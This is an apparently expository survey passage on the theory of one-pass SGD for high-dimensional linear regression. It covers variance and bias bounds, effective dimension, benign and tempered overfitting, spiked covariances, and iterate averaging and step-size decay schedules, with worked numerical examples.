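variance ≥ (σ²/50) (k*/N + Nγ² Σ_{i>k*} λ_i²).

The proof uses the same recursion but leaves out the scatter from random inputs. Scatter can only add error, so the result is a lower bound on C_t. The constant is small mostly because the proof treats each direction in the head as if its eigenvalue were exactly at the cut-off. The product of the two shares then averages only about 0.1, and a factor of 1/4 from earlier steps reduces this to 1/40. The constant for the tail is 1/50, and the theorem uses this smaller number for both.

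The two bounds contain the same bracketed expression, so if the noise is independent and γ is a fixed fraction below its limit, the variance error tends to zero if and only if D/N does. A better proof could not change the dependence on N or on the eigenvalues.

However, the upper bound is 50/(1 − γα tr(H)) times the lower bound. This ratio is 100 in the worked example, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1/(α tr(H)), even though Gaussian SGD is still stable there. In the example, cutting the step size tenfold reduced D by a factor of 3.2, far less than the ratio between the bounds, so the bounds alone don't prove that the variance error fell at all.

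For Gaussian inputs we can calculate the variance error itself. The noise in example j enters the average along v_i in proportion to the share that SGD learns in the remaining N − j steps. Without the scatter from random inputs, each direction contributes exactly σ²/(2N) times the mean square of this share over all j. This contribution is σ²/(2N) far above the cut-off, as in ordinary regression, about σ²/(12N) at the cut-off, and (γNλ_i)²σ²/(6N) deep in the tail. Scatter raises the total by about 10 per cent at the larger step size and 1 per cent at the smaller.

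| Step size | Lower bound | Variance error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 0.00008σ² | 0.0012σ² | 0.0084σ² |
| 0.0101 | 0.00003σ² | 0.0003σ² | 0.0014σ² |

So the smaller step size reduces the variance error by a factor of 3.6. The upper bound is too high by a factor of seven at the larger step size and four at the smaller, and the lower bound is too low by a factor of more than ten at both. Much of the slack in the upper bound comes from directions near the cut-off, which have almost full weight in D.

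Other proofs give different constants. When d is small enough that every direction is in the head, the bound of Jain and colleagues keeps the correct factor ½ and is the better choice. The shorter Gaussian argument of Meterez and colleagues has a smaller prefactor, 1.5 instead of 2 in the worked example, but it multiplies the tail sum by 16. Its bound in that example is 0.031σ², nearly four times that of Zou and colleagues.

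### Noise that depends on the inputs

The upper bound doesn't require label noise to be independent of the features, but σ² is then the noise level in the noisiest direction. Suppose that 100 independent Gaussian features all have variance 1, and that the label error is the first feature times an independent standard Gaussian variable. Large values of the first feature coincide with large errors, so the noise level is 3 along that feature and 1 along each of the other 99. The bound uses σ² = 3 for every direction, although the average is 1.02.

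In finite dimensions, Jain and colleagues avoid most of this loss. The leading term of their bound uses the average noise level, and the worst direction affects only the feedback term, which is proportional to γR²/(1 − γR²). With a small enough step size, their bound for this example is close to 51/N, compared with 150/N using the worst-case noise level.

Labels can also be noisy because they come from sources that disagree. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, randomly mix real examples with a fraction p whose labels come from a different linear rule, such as a biased teacher model. They analyse the last iterate under a decaying step size, with N/log N in place of N in the effective dimension. If Δ² is the mean squared difference between the two rules' predictions, their upper bound contains a term of order αpΔ²D/N. Randomly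 alternating between the rules therefore acts like extra label noise, and its effect shrinks with more data as long as D/N does. The mixture also pulls the weights steadily towards the wrong rule, which causes an error that tends to order p²Δ² and that more data doesn't remove when p is fixed.

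## Bias: how the target lines up with the eigenvectors

The bias error depends on how far SGD starts from the target w* and along which eigenvectors, while the variance error is the same for every w*. If δ_i = v_iᵀ(w₀ − w*) is the starting error along v_i, SGD begins with an excess risk of ½ Σ_i λ_iδ_i².

### The head and the tail of the starting error

Suppose for the moment that every step uses the true gradient. Each step then multiplies the error along v_i by 1 − γλ_i, and averaging the iterates w₀ to w_{N−1} leaves the fraction

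(1/N) Σ_{t<N} (1 − γλ_i)^t = s_i/(γNλ_i), where s_i = 1 − (1 − γλ_i)^N

is the share learned after N steps. The excess risk of the average is therefore exactly

(1/2) · (1/(γN)²) Σ_i s_i²δ_i²/λ_i.

As in the variance calculation, the share is at most 1 and at most γNλ_i. Using the smaller limit on each side of the cut-off k* gives

excess risk ≤ ½ [(1/(γN)²) Σ_{i≤k*} δ_i²/λ_i + Σ_{i>k*} λ_iδ_i²].

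In the head, the starting risk along v_i shrinks by a factor of (γNλ_i)², so doubling the number of examples quarters the risk that remains. The average still includes the early iterates, so it does far worse here than the last iterate alone, whose error falls exponentially. In the tail, the bound equals the starting risk, and SGD has made almost no progress.

For real SGD, Zou and colleagues bound the bias error by the same bracketed expression without the ½, plus a term that accounts for the randomness of the inputs.

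### Why the proof adds up the errors first

The variance proof controlled the scatter from random inputs with a single bound on C_t that holds at every step. A bound of this kind on B_t would have to cover B₀, so it would count scatter from the full starting error at every step, even after most of that error has gone.

The total scatter over the run is much smaller. By the earlier inequality for E‖b_t‖², each step reduces the expected squared length of the error by at least γ(2 − γα tr(H)) tr(HB_t). Summing over all steps gives

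Σ_{t<N} tr(HB_t) ≤ ‖w₀ − w*‖² / (γ(2 − γα tr(H))).

In the worked example with Gaussian inputs, λ_i = i⁻², N = 10,000 and γ = 0.101, the left-hand side is at most 6.6 if the starting error is 1 along the first eigenvector. A bound based on B₀ would be 10,000, because it counts 1 for each step.

The proof therefore works with the running sum S_N = B₀ + ... + B_{N−1}. Replacing the exponent N − t by N in the earlier inequality for the averaged output gives

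bias ≤ (1/(γN²)) tr[(I − (I − γH)^N) S_N],

so only the sum matters. Since the sum grows with the number of steps, as C_t does, the two-stage argument used for C_t applies to it and gives

S_N ≼ Σ_{k<N} (I − γH)^k (B₀ + cH) (I − γH)^k,

where c = γα/(1 − γα tr(H)) · Σ_i (1 − (1 − γλ_i)^(2N)) δ_i².

The matrix B₀ produces the head and tail sums above. The matrix cH is proportional to H, exactly like fresh label noise.

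### Unlearned signal acts like label noise

Inserting cH into the bias bound gives the extra term

2α/(1 − γα tr(H)) · U · D/N, with U = (1/(γN)) Σ_{i≤k*} δ_i² + Σ_{i>k*} λ_iδ_i².

Here D is the effective dimension from the variance bound, σ²/(1 − γα tr(H)) · D/N. Even with perfect labels, there is thus an error of the same form as the one from label noise, with 2αU in place of σ². This is because each SGD update depends on the whole gap between prediction and response. A single example isn't enough to separate label noise from signal that SGD hasn't learned yet, so both shift the weights along x. Up to a constant factor, U bounds the variance of this unlearned signal, averaged over the run. *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* adds U to σ² and calls the total the effective noise.

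U never exceeds Σ_i λ_iδ_i², the variance of the initial signal ⟨w₀ − w*, x⟩. If that variance is at most σ², the random inputs raise the noise bound by at most a constant factor. They matter when the signal is much stronger than the noise, especially when the labels are noise-free.

The location of the signal also matters. If the signal is in the tail, even descent with the true gradient would leave most of the error, and at half the step-size limit the extra term adds at most twice the tail sum. If the signal lies along a head direction, the ratio of the extra term to the head sum is of order γλ_iD. This ratio can be well above 1 for the largest eigenvalues, so most of the remaining bias there may come from scatter.

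Zou and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the excess risk that contains the same expressions, under the conditions of their variance lower bound. For Gaussian inputs, its constants are 1/100 for the head and tail sums and about 1/1000 for the extra term. The bias bound therefore has the right form up to constants.

### Two targets with the same signal

In the worked example γN is about 1,013, k* is 31 and D is 41.9. Let SGD start from zero, and compare two targets. One has length 1 and lies along the first eigenvector, where λ₁ = 1. The other has length 100 and lies along the hundredth, where λ₁₀₀ = 0.0001. Both produce a signal of variance 1, and in both cases predicting 0 has an excess risk of 0.5. The bias errors after 10,000 examples are very different:

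| | Target along v₁ | Target along v₁₀₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting excess risk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left by the true gradient | 0.0000005 | 0.452 |
| Added by random inputs | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Bias error of SGD | 0.0000015 | 0.453 |

With the true gradient, the risk of the first target would fall to about a millionth of its starting value, since 1/1,013² is roughly 10⁻⁶. Random inputs triple this remaining risk. Along v₁₀₀, only 9.6 per cent of the target is learned, and the average contains even less of it, so about 90 per cent of the starting risk remains.

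The scatter along v₁₀₀ is a thousand times larger than along v₁, because the signal along v₁₀₀ stays unlearned and every step scatters it again. It contributes 0.001, which is negligible next to 0.452 and close to the variance error of 0.0012 that label noise of variance 1 causes in this example. The theoretical bounds on the scatter are 0.00005 along v₁ and 0.05 along v₁₀₀. Both are nearly fifty times too high, but their ratio is correct.

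These formulas depend on w₀ and w* only through the difference w₀ − w*. A better starting point therefore helps most if it is accurate along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, where SGD takes longest to correct errors.

### A bound that ignores alignment

If nothing is known about the direction of w₀ − w*, its length still gives a guarantee. In the head, λ_i is at least 1/(γN), so the coefficient 1/((γN)²λ_i) is at most 1/(γN). In the tail, the coefficient λ_i is below 1/(γN) by definition. The head and tail sums together are therefore at most ‖w₀ − w*‖²/(γN). The extra term has the same order, because U is also at most ‖w₀ − w*‖²/(γN) and D/N is at most γ tr(H). At half the step-size limit, γ = 1/(2α tr(H)), Zou and colleagues obtain a contribution to the excess risk of at most

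8α tr(H) ‖w₀ − w*‖²/N.

A shorter argument gives a better constant. The risk is convex, so the risk of the averaged iterate is at most the average risk of the iterates, which is Σ_t tr(HB_t)/(2N). The bound on the total scatter then limits the bias error to (2/3)α tr(H)‖w₀ − w*‖²/N at the same step size. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) proves a similar bound, ‖w₀ − w*‖²/(2γN), for noise-free SGD when γ‖x‖² ≤ 1 for every input.

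These bounds hold for every spectrum and any number of features, but they do not account for some directions being harder to learn than others. For the target along v₁, the tighter bound is 0.0003, about two hundred times the actual bias. For the target along v₁₀₀, it is 3.3, more than SGD's initial risk.

### Rates without label noise

In general, no method can reduce the excess risk faster than 1/N when the labels are noisy. Without noise, the rate of SGD depends only on the bias process and can be faster. Berthier, Bach and Gaillard (2020), in *Tight Nonparametric Convergence Rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, suggest noiseless tasks such as telling cats from dogs in photographs, where the picture determines the label but the rule is complicated. They study one-pass SGD from w₀ = 0, with ‖x‖² ≤ R² and any constant step size up to 1/R², under two further assumptions.

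The assumption on the target is a source condition, which requires the sum Σ_i λ_i^(1−2r) (v_iᵀw*)² to be finite for some r ≥ ½. For r = ½, this means w* has finite length. A larger r forces w* to have less weight along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The assumption on the inputs is that ‖H^(−q/2)x‖² is bounded for some q ≥ 0, so individual inputs also have little weight in those directions. For a power-law spectrum λ_i = i^(−a), this requires q to be below 1 − 1/a.

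Under these assumptions, they proved that the lowest expected risk among the first N iterates is at most of order

N^(−min(2r, 1+q)).

They also proved a nearly matching lower bound. If either the target or the inputs are less regular than this, the risk of the last iterate can't keep falling at a faster power of N. For a power-law spectrum, the exponent is therefore essentially the smaller of 2r and 2 − 1/a.

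Descent on the true gradient gives the exponent 2r. Random inputs impose the limit 2 − 1/a through the extra term in the bias bound, U · D/N. For a target in the head, U is of order 1/N. The effective dimension D of a power-law spectrum grows as N^(1/a), so the extra term is of order N^(−2+1/a). In the example with a = 2, the scatter from a target along v₁ falls as N^(−1.5), however quickly descent on the true gradient fits that target.

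Berthier and colleagues could bound only the best of the iterates, and left it open whether the last one does as well. Varre, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Last iterate convergence of SGD for Least-Squares in the Interpolation regime*, gave a largely positive answer. Assuming only that E[‖x‖²xxᵀ] ≼ R²H and that w* has finite length, they proved that after N steps with γ = 1/(4R² ln N) the last iterate has a risk of at most

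3R²‖w*‖² (ln N)/N.

A slightly stronger condition on the inputs and the target removes the logarithm from both the step size and the rate. Under moment versions of the source and input conditions, with q strictly between 0 and 1, the last iterate reaches the full rate N^(−min(2r, 1+q)), even for targets of infinite length, with r below ½. However, the permitted step size depends on q, which Berthier and colleagues did not need to know.

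Varre and colleagues checked the exponents on Gaussian inputs with 300 features. For eigenvalues i⁻² and r = ½ the predicted rate is 1/N, and for eigenvalues i⁻⁴ and r = 1 it is N^(−1.75). The measured risks followed both predictions, and the last iterate had slightly lower risk than the average of the iterates.

What remained was a 1/N bound for the last iterate at the natural step size 1/R², with no condition on w* beyond finite length. The difficulty is that scattered error can make the risk rise from one step to the next. Dereziński and Dong's paper on the greedy step size reached N^(−3/4) for bounded inputs, and found that its method could not go much further. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, then reported a proof of

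risk ≤ 3R²‖w*‖²/(N + 1).

Google's Gemini Deep Think suggested the key inequality, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro proved it. The proof compares a run of N + 1 steps with the N + 1 shorter runs that each leave out one step. Since the examples are independent and identically distributed, each shorter run has the same distribution as a run of N steps. The total effect of all the deletions stays below a constant, so the average effect of one deletion is at most of order 1/N. This average is also the expected progress in one step, which bounds the current risk. The inequality requires γ‖x‖² ≤ 1 for every input, so the inputs must be bounded, which rules out Gaussian inputs.

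Schliserman and Koren (October 2026) extended the 1/N rate to every constant step size below 2/R², again for bounded inputs, in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*. They use the same idea of deleting steps, but replace the complex analysis in the earlier proof with standard tools from convex optimisation. The constant in their bound grows without limit as the step size approaches 2/R².

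### Choosing the step size

With noisy labels, the step size γ has to balance bias against variance, because raising γN reduces the bias but increases the variance. In a single pass, the size of the dataset fixes N, so only γ can be adjusted.

The next table gives the excess risk for the same two targets in the worked example, with N = 10,000 and label noise of variance 1. The figures include the scatter from random inputs.

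| Step size γ | Variance error | Excess risk, target along v₁ | Excess risk, target along v₁₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00008 | 0.0051 | 0.50 |
| 0.008 | 0.00029 | 0.00037 | 0.50 |
| 0.101 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.41 |

For the target along v₁, the best step size γ is about 0.008, far below the limit of about 0.20 from the general theory. At γ = 0.001, SGD converges too slowly even along v₁, and almost all of the excess risk is bias. At γ = 0.101, the bias is negligible, but SGD fits noise along dozens of directions that contain no signal, which makes the risk three times the minimum.

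The bias for this target is close to δ₁²/(2(γN)²), and for this spectrum the variance grows roughly as σ²√(γN)/N. Their sum is smallest when γN is proportional to (Nδ₁²/σ²)^(2/5). The best step size γ is therefore larger when the signal is stronger or the labels have less noise, and smaller when there are more data. With a million examples, the best γN rises from 80 to about 500, so the best γ falls to 0.0005.

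For the target along v₁₀₀, the largest step size in the table is best, because the bias is more than 200 times the variance error at every step size listed. Even so, about four fifths of the starting risk remains at γ = 0.2. No stable step size can make up for the shortage of examples. At γ = 0.101, halving the starting risk would take about 73,000 examples.

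## Which spectra let SGD predict well

Set the step size to a constant fraction of its limit, and suppose that tr(H) and the starting error ‖w₀ − w*‖ stay bounded as N grows. The bias error is then at most of order 1/N for every spectrum, so the outcome depends on the variance error, which is of order σ²D/N. It tends to zero if

k* = o(N) and Σ_{i>k*} λ_i² = o(1/N).

The number of head directions must grow more slowly than N, and the sum of the squared tail eigenvalues must fall faster than 1/N. Zou and colleagues derived these conditions from their upper bound. For Gaussian inputs with independent noise, both conditions are also necessary.

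### Rates for four spectra

Take a power law first, λ_k = k^(−(1+r)) with r > 0. An eigenvalue reaches 1/(γN) as long as k^(1+r) ≤ γN, so k* is about (γN)^(1/(1+r)). Replacing the tail sum by an integral gives

Σ_{i>k*} λ_i² ≈ k*^(−(1+2r)) / (1 + 2r).

Since (γN)² is about k*^(2+2r), the tail adds k*/(1 + 2r) to the effective dimension, which is the same order as the head's contribution. So D/N is of order N^(1/(1+r)) / N = N^(−r/(1+r)). For eigenvalues k⁻², this is N^(−1/2).

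When the eigenvalues decay exponentially, as λ_k = e^(−k), the cut-off index is ln(γN) rounded down, and few eigenvalues lie near the cut-off. The squared eigenvalues past it form a geometric series whose first term is below 1/(γN)², so they add less than 1/(1 − e⁻²) ≈ 1.16 to D, however large N is. D/N is therefore of order log(N)/N.

The slowest decay in Zou and colleagues' list is λ_k = 1/(k log^β(k+1)) with β > 1, where the sum of the eigenvalues is only just finite. Here k* is of order N/log^β N, and the tail again adds about as much to D as the head, so D/N falls as log^(−β) N.

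Their remaining example has s = N^r large eigenvalues, each equal to 1/s, and a flat tail of d − s eigenvalues, each equal to 1/(d − s), where d = N^q. For r < 1 and q > 1, the head consists of the s large eigenvalues, and the tail adds (γN)²/(d − s) to D. The variance error is therefore of order N^(r−1) + N^(1−q), which is small only when s is much smaller than N and d − s is much larger than N.

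The table gives D/N for Gaussian inputs at half the step-size limit.

| Eigenvalues | D/N at N = 10,000 | D/N at N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−k) | 0.0008 | 0.00001 |
| k⁻² | 0.0042 | 0.0004 |
| block of √N, flat tail, d = N^1.5 | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |
| 1/(k log²(k+1)) | 0.0056 | 0.0017 |

On the logarithmic spectrum, a hundred times as much data reduces D/N only by a factor of 3.3.

These rates assume a fixed step size, and a smaller one can do better. For eigenvalues k⁻², shrinking γ as N^(−1/3) balances the bias and variance bounds and improves the guarantee from N^(−1/2) to N^(−2/3).

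### Isotropic data

The test fails when all eigenvalues are equal and the number of features grows in proportion to the number of samples. For example, suppose λ_i = 1/d with d = N, and γ = 1/6, which is half the limit for Gaussian inputs. The cut-off 6/N is six times every eigenvalue, so the head is empty. The sum of squared eigenvalues is 1/N, which is not o(1/N), and D/N is 1/36 for every N.

That floor is low only because SGD learns so little. After N steps it has learned 15 per cent of the target in each direction, and the averaged output still has about 85 per cent of the starting risk. If the signal ⟨w*, x⟩ has variance 1, the bias error is about 0.42, far more than the noise contributes. Keeping the signal at variance 1 requires ‖w*‖² = d, so the starting error isn't bounded either. When d is much larger than N, the variance error tends to zero, but SGD learns almost nothing.

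The block spectrum fails in the same way at the edges of its range, where r = 1 or q = 1. One of its two groups then has about as many equal eigenvalues as there are examples, so D/N no longer vanishes.

### When SGD overfits its training data

A small test risk does not show how closely SGD fits the training data. Zou and colleagues measured both in a simulation with Gaussian inputs, d = 2,000, noise variance 1 and the i-th target weight equal to 1/i, averaging over 20 runs.

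| Eigenvalues | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i | fitted more closely than by the true model | poor predictions |
| 1/(i log² i) | fitted more closely than by the true model | excess risk close to zero |
| 1/i² | not fitted closely | excess risk close to zero |

The middle row is benign overfitting, because SGD has fitted part of the noise and still predicts well. Zou and colleagues also use the term whenever the excess risk vanishes, which would include the last row.

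SGD can overfit examples even though it uses each one only once. A step on (x_t, y_t) multiplies the error on that example by 1 − γ‖x_t‖². Later steps overwrite the part of this correction in directions with large eigenvalues, where all inputs vary a lot, but barely change the part in the tail. When the eigenvalues are 1/i², the ten largest make up 94 per cent of tr(H), so later steps soon overwrite most of the fit. When they are 1/i, the ten largest make up only 36 per cent, and much of the fit survives to the end of the run.

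This retained noise is harmful on the 1/i spectrum. There D is about 2γN until γN approaches 2,000, so D/N stays near 2γ and more data doesn't reduce the variance error. The extra factor log² i makes the tail decay just fast enough to avoid this.

### Why interpolation needs a slowly decaying tail

The minimum-norm interpolator fits every label exactly, so its weights have to contain all of the noise. Whether this is harmless depends on the tail. Suppose that the directions beyond some index ℓ are so numerous that the tail parts of the N inputs are nearly perpendicular, each with squared length close to

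T = Σ_{i>ℓ} λ_i.

The interpolator can then absorb the label error ξ_j by adding ξ_j/T times the tail part of x_j to the weights, which hardly affects its fit to the other examples. On a new input x, this shifts the prediction by ξ_j/T times the inner product of two unrelated tail parts, which has mean zero and variance Σ_{i>ℓ} λ_i². Over all N examples, the expected squared shift is

σ² N Σ_{i>ℓ} λ_i² / T² = σ² N/R_ℓ, where R_ℓ = T² / Σ_{i>ℓ} λ_i².

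R_ℓ is an effective rank. It equals the number of tail directions when their eigenvalues are equal and is smaller when they are unequal. Noise spread over many more than N directions adds little error in any of them.

Bartlett and colleagues made this precise. They take ℓ to be the smallest index at which T/λ_{ℓ+1} is at least bN, for a constant b, and prove that the variance error is within constant factors of

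σ² (ℓ/N + N/R_ℓ)

as long as ℓ is below a constant fraction of N. If it isn't, the excess risk is at least a constant multiple of σ². *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) describes the tail as a source of implicit regularisation, because it adds roughly T times the identity to XXᵀ, just as a ridge penalty would.

SGD's variance bound has the same form, with γ² in place of 1/T². But the user chooses γ, below a constant multiple of 1/tr(H), whereas T is the sum of the eigenvalues after the head. If the eigenvalues decay fast, T is tiny and the interpolator has almost no regularisation. Fast decay helps SGD because it makes both k* and the tail sum in its bound small.

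For a power law i^(−a), the ratio T/λ_{ℓ+1} is about ℓ/(a − 1). It reaches bN only when ℓ is proportional to N, so the variance error cannot vanish. For e^(−i), the ratio is 1.58 at every index and never reaches bN. For 1/(i log^β i), the ratio is about i log(i)/(β − 1), which reaches bN at an ℓ of order N/log N. Both terms of the bound then fall as 1/log N, which is enough for benign overfitting but slower than SGD's rate of log^(−β) N. In the family k^(−α) log^(−β)(k+1), Bartlett and colleagues proved that overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. SGD succeeds in that case and for every α > 1.

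In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) calculated the interpolator's excess risk outside the benign range. If the eigenvalues follow a power law i^(−a), the excess risk tends to (a − 1)σ²/2, which they call tempered overfitting. If the eigenvalues fall faster than any power, as e^(−i) does, the excess risk grows without limit, which they call catastrophic. They used a non-rigorous risk formula from statistical physics. It matched their simulations, and other researchers have proved error bounds for it under suitable conditions on the inputs.

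In that formula, the interpolator behaves like a ridge regression with the penalty κ that solves

Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) = N.

For eigenvalues i⁻² and N = 10,000, κ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. About 6,400 eigenvalues exceed κ, while 31 exceed SGD's cut-off when the step size is half its limit. The interpolator's variance error is 0.5σ², as large as the unavoidable risk, while SGD's is 0.0012σ².

In finite dimensions, the interpolator can predict well on more spectra. On the block spectrum, ℓ = s and R_ℓ = d − s, so the interpolator's variance error has the same rate as SGD's. Bartlett and colleagues also show that adding a small isotropic component can make overfitting benign when a spectrum decays too fast. Their example adds a small constant ε to each of the first p eigenvalues of an exponentially decaying spectrum and sets the rest to zero. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than N and the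 total εp is small compared with N, but not exponentially small. They regard this finite-dimensional setting as typical for benign overfitting, and the infinite-dimensional one as a special case. Wu and colleagues link the problems on which GD does much worse than SGD to the same kind of spectrum.

### Spikes and alignment

The interpolator's risk depends on the direction of the signal as well as the spectrum. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) separates two causes of failure. A poorly spread tail produces variance, and an unfavourable signal direction produces bias. Recent work on spiked covariances, where a few eigenvalues are much larger than a flat bulk, isolates the effect of signal direction.

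Spikes hardly affect the variance error. In *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026) write this error as (σ²/2) · v/(1 − v), where v is the sum of the squared shares λ_i/(λ_i + κ), divided by N. They prove that changing the covariance in k directions, by any amount, changes v by at most 3k/N. The variance error is much more sensitive to changes in the bulk. Their example of a benign covariance acquires a variance error of 0.085σ² after a change that is negligible relative to its largest eigenvalue, because the tail eigenvalues that spread the noise are also tiny.

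Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, derive the interpolator's exact limiting risk for one spike. Let the bulk variance be 1, the variance along the spike 1 + ρ, and d/N = c > 1. For a target of length 1 along the spike, their formula simplifies to a bias error of

½ (1 + ρ) · (1 − 1/c) · (c/(c + ρ))².

Label noise adds σ²/(2(c − 1)), whatever the spike. With c = 100:

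| Spike strength ρ | Excess risk of predicting 0 | Bias error of the interpolator | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 99% |
| 100 | 50.5 | 12.5 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.485 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.005 | 0.000001% |

As the spike grows, the bias error rises and then falls. Li and Sonthalia accordingly report that for large c an aligned target passes from tempered to catastrophic overfitting, back to tempered, and finally to benign. They also find that alignment reduces the risk only if ρ > c(c − 2). Both results assume a fixed length of w*, so the signal grows with the spike, and in the catastrophic range it grows faster than the interpolator learns it. Relative to the signal, as shown in the last column, the error always falls as the spike grows.

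The results are less favourable if the labels depend on the spike and the bulk in different proportions from the inputs. The linear model is then wrong, and even perfect alignment with a very strong spike gives only tempered overfitting, unless the test distribution also changes in a particular way.

The interpolator recovers only part of an aligned target, about half of it at ρ = c = 100, so multiplying all its weights by a suitable constant above 1 can lower the test error. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) shows this for Gaussian inputs with d/N growing without limit, provided that the target is sufficiently aligned with the large eigenvalues relative to the noise. The result covers power-law and two-block spectra, and spiked spectra under further assumptions. In these problems the interpolator fits every training label but is still over-regularised along the directions that carry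 the signal.

SGD has a similar threshold. If ρ is small compared with d, SGD's cut-off at half the step-size limit is about 6c, so it learns the spike well only if ρ is well above 6c. A spike also raises tr(H), which lowers SGD's largest safe step size for every direction, a side effect that the interpolator doesn't have. Adding one eigenvalue of 100 to the spectrum i⁻² reduces the theoretical step-size limit for Gaussian inputs from 0.20 to 0.0033. SGD then needs about sixty times as many examples to reach the same cut-off, even if the new feature has nothing to do with the labels.

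## Averaging, tail averaging and step-size decay

At a constant step size, the last iterate has a noise floor. In the worked example, with λ_i = i⁻², γ = 0.101 and N = 10,000, this floor is 0.049σ², about forty times the variance error of plain averaging. But the bias along head directions shrinks far more slowly with plain averaging than it does in the last iterate.

### Discarding the early iterates

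Tail averaging discards the first s iterates and averages the remaining M = N − s. The bias then behaves like that of a plain average of M iterates started at w_s. With the true gradient, the first s steps multiply the error along v_i by (1 − γλ_i)^s, so they multiply the bias along v_i by (1 − γλ_i)^(2s).

The variance changes less favourably, because label noise has already built up when the averaging begins. Zou and colleagues account for this with two cut-offs. Let k_M be the number of eigenvalues of at least 1/(γM), and let k* be, as before, the number of at least 1/(γN). With δ_i for the starting error along v_i, their bound on the excess risk is twice the sum of a bias part,

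(1/(γM)²) Σ_{i≤k_M} (1 − γλ_i)^(2s) δ_i²/λ_i + Σ_{i>k_M} (1 − γλ_i)^(2s) λ_iδ_i²,

a noise part,

σ²/(1 − γα tr(H)) · (k_M/M + γ Σ_{k_M<i≤k*} λ_i + γ²N Σ_{i>k*} λ_i²),

and a term for the scatter from random inputs.

The middle sum in the noise part does not appear in the bound for plain averaging. Along the directions between the two cut-offs, N steps are enough for the noise to reach its full level, but M iterates are too few to average it out. If s = N/2, each direction adds at most twice what it added to the bound for plain averaging. But the bias along every direction well inside the head is multiplied by an exponentially small factor. The bias along tail directions barely shrinks, since (1 − γλ_i)^(2s) is close to 1 there.

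In the worked example, a target of length 10 along v₁₀ gives a signal variance of 1 and a starting excess risk of 0.5. Plain averaging leaves a bias error of 0.005. Discarding the first 5,000 iterates reduces the bias error to about 0.00002 but raises the variance error from 0.0012σ² to 0.0022σ². With σ² = 1, the excess risk falls by almost two thirds. Using the true gradient would leave a bias error of less than 0.000001. The rest of the 0.00002 is error that random inputs scattered into slower directions early in the run.

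The scatter term in the upper bound has no exponential factor, and it includes signal in the head that the matching lower bound omits. Zhao and colleagues later closed this gap between the bounds. In a simulation with 200 features, two spectra and three targets, Zou and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each method and averaged the results over 20 runs. Tail averaging predicted better than plain averaging.

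### Moving averages

Tail averaging requires a choice of s, which should be proportional to N, so the user has to know the length of the run in advance. An exponential moving average avoids this by updating a second weight vector at every step,

w̄_t = βw̄_{t−1} + (1 − β)w_{t−1}, with w̄₀ = w₀,

where β is slightly below 1. The average remembers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) iterates. *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average* compares it with the other outputs, direction by direction:

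| Output | Decay of the head bias | Order of the variance from v_i, divided by σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | exponential in N | min(γλ_i, Nγ²λ_i²) |
| Plain average | polynomial in N | min(1/N, Nγ²λ_i²) |
| Tail average | exponential in s | min(1/M, γλ_i, Nγ²λ_i²) |
| Moving average | exponential in N | min(1 − β, γλ_i, Nγ²λ_i²) |

The variance of the moving average thus has the same order as that of a tail average over M = 1/(1 − β) iterates. The biases differ because the starting point always keeps a weight of β^N in the moving average. Matching a tail average over half of the run requires 1 − β = 2/N, which makes β^N about 13.5 per cent. For the target along v₁₀, the bias error would then be 0.014, nearly three times that of plain averaging.

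The exponential decay in the table therefore holds for a fixed β, which leaves a noise floor of its own. Both errors vanish only if 1 − β shrinks with N, but more slowly than 1/N. The lower bound in the same analysis assumes β^(N−1) ≤ 1/N, so 1 − β is at least about (ln N)/N. At that value, the variance in the head is a logarithmic factor higher than for tail averaging.

The analysis includes a simulation with 2,000 features, eigenvalues i⁻², γ = 0.2 and N = 3,000. With β = 0.995, the moving average's bias eventually fell about as fast as the last iterate's, with much smaller fluctuations. The moving average's variance was slightly higher than that of tail averaging with s = 1,000, as one would expect, because it effectively averages 200 iterates rather than 2,000. Runs with β = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 ended with similar biases, probably because the slowest directions dominate by then and β hardly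 affects them.

### Halving the step size

In deep learning, engineers more often keep the last iterate and reduce the step size during training. *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* studies a schedule that holds the step size at γ for s steps and then halves it every K steps, where

K = (N − s)/log₂(N − s).

By the end, the step size is roughly γ/(N − s).

Along a head direction with eigenvalue λ, each phase of K steps erases the noise from earlier phases while the step size is well above 1/(λK). Once the step size falls below 1/(λK), the earlier noise mostly stops decaying, and SGD adds very little new noise. The noise therefore stays near the level it had when the step size was about 1/(λK), which corresponds to a risk of order σ²/K regardless of λ. Tail averaging over K iterates would give the same order.

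The full variance bound has this form too. It is 8σ²/(1 − γα tr(H)) times D_K/K, with

D_K = k_K + γK Σ_{k_K<i≤k†} λ_i + γ²K(s + K) Σ_{i>k†} λ_i²,

where k_K counts the eigenvalues of at least 1/(γK) and k† those of at least 1/(γ(s + K)). If the halving starts at once, with s = 0, the step sizes add up to about 2γK. The run then covers about as much ground as N/log N steps at full size, which the analysis calls the effective number of steps. For N = 10,000 this is about 750.

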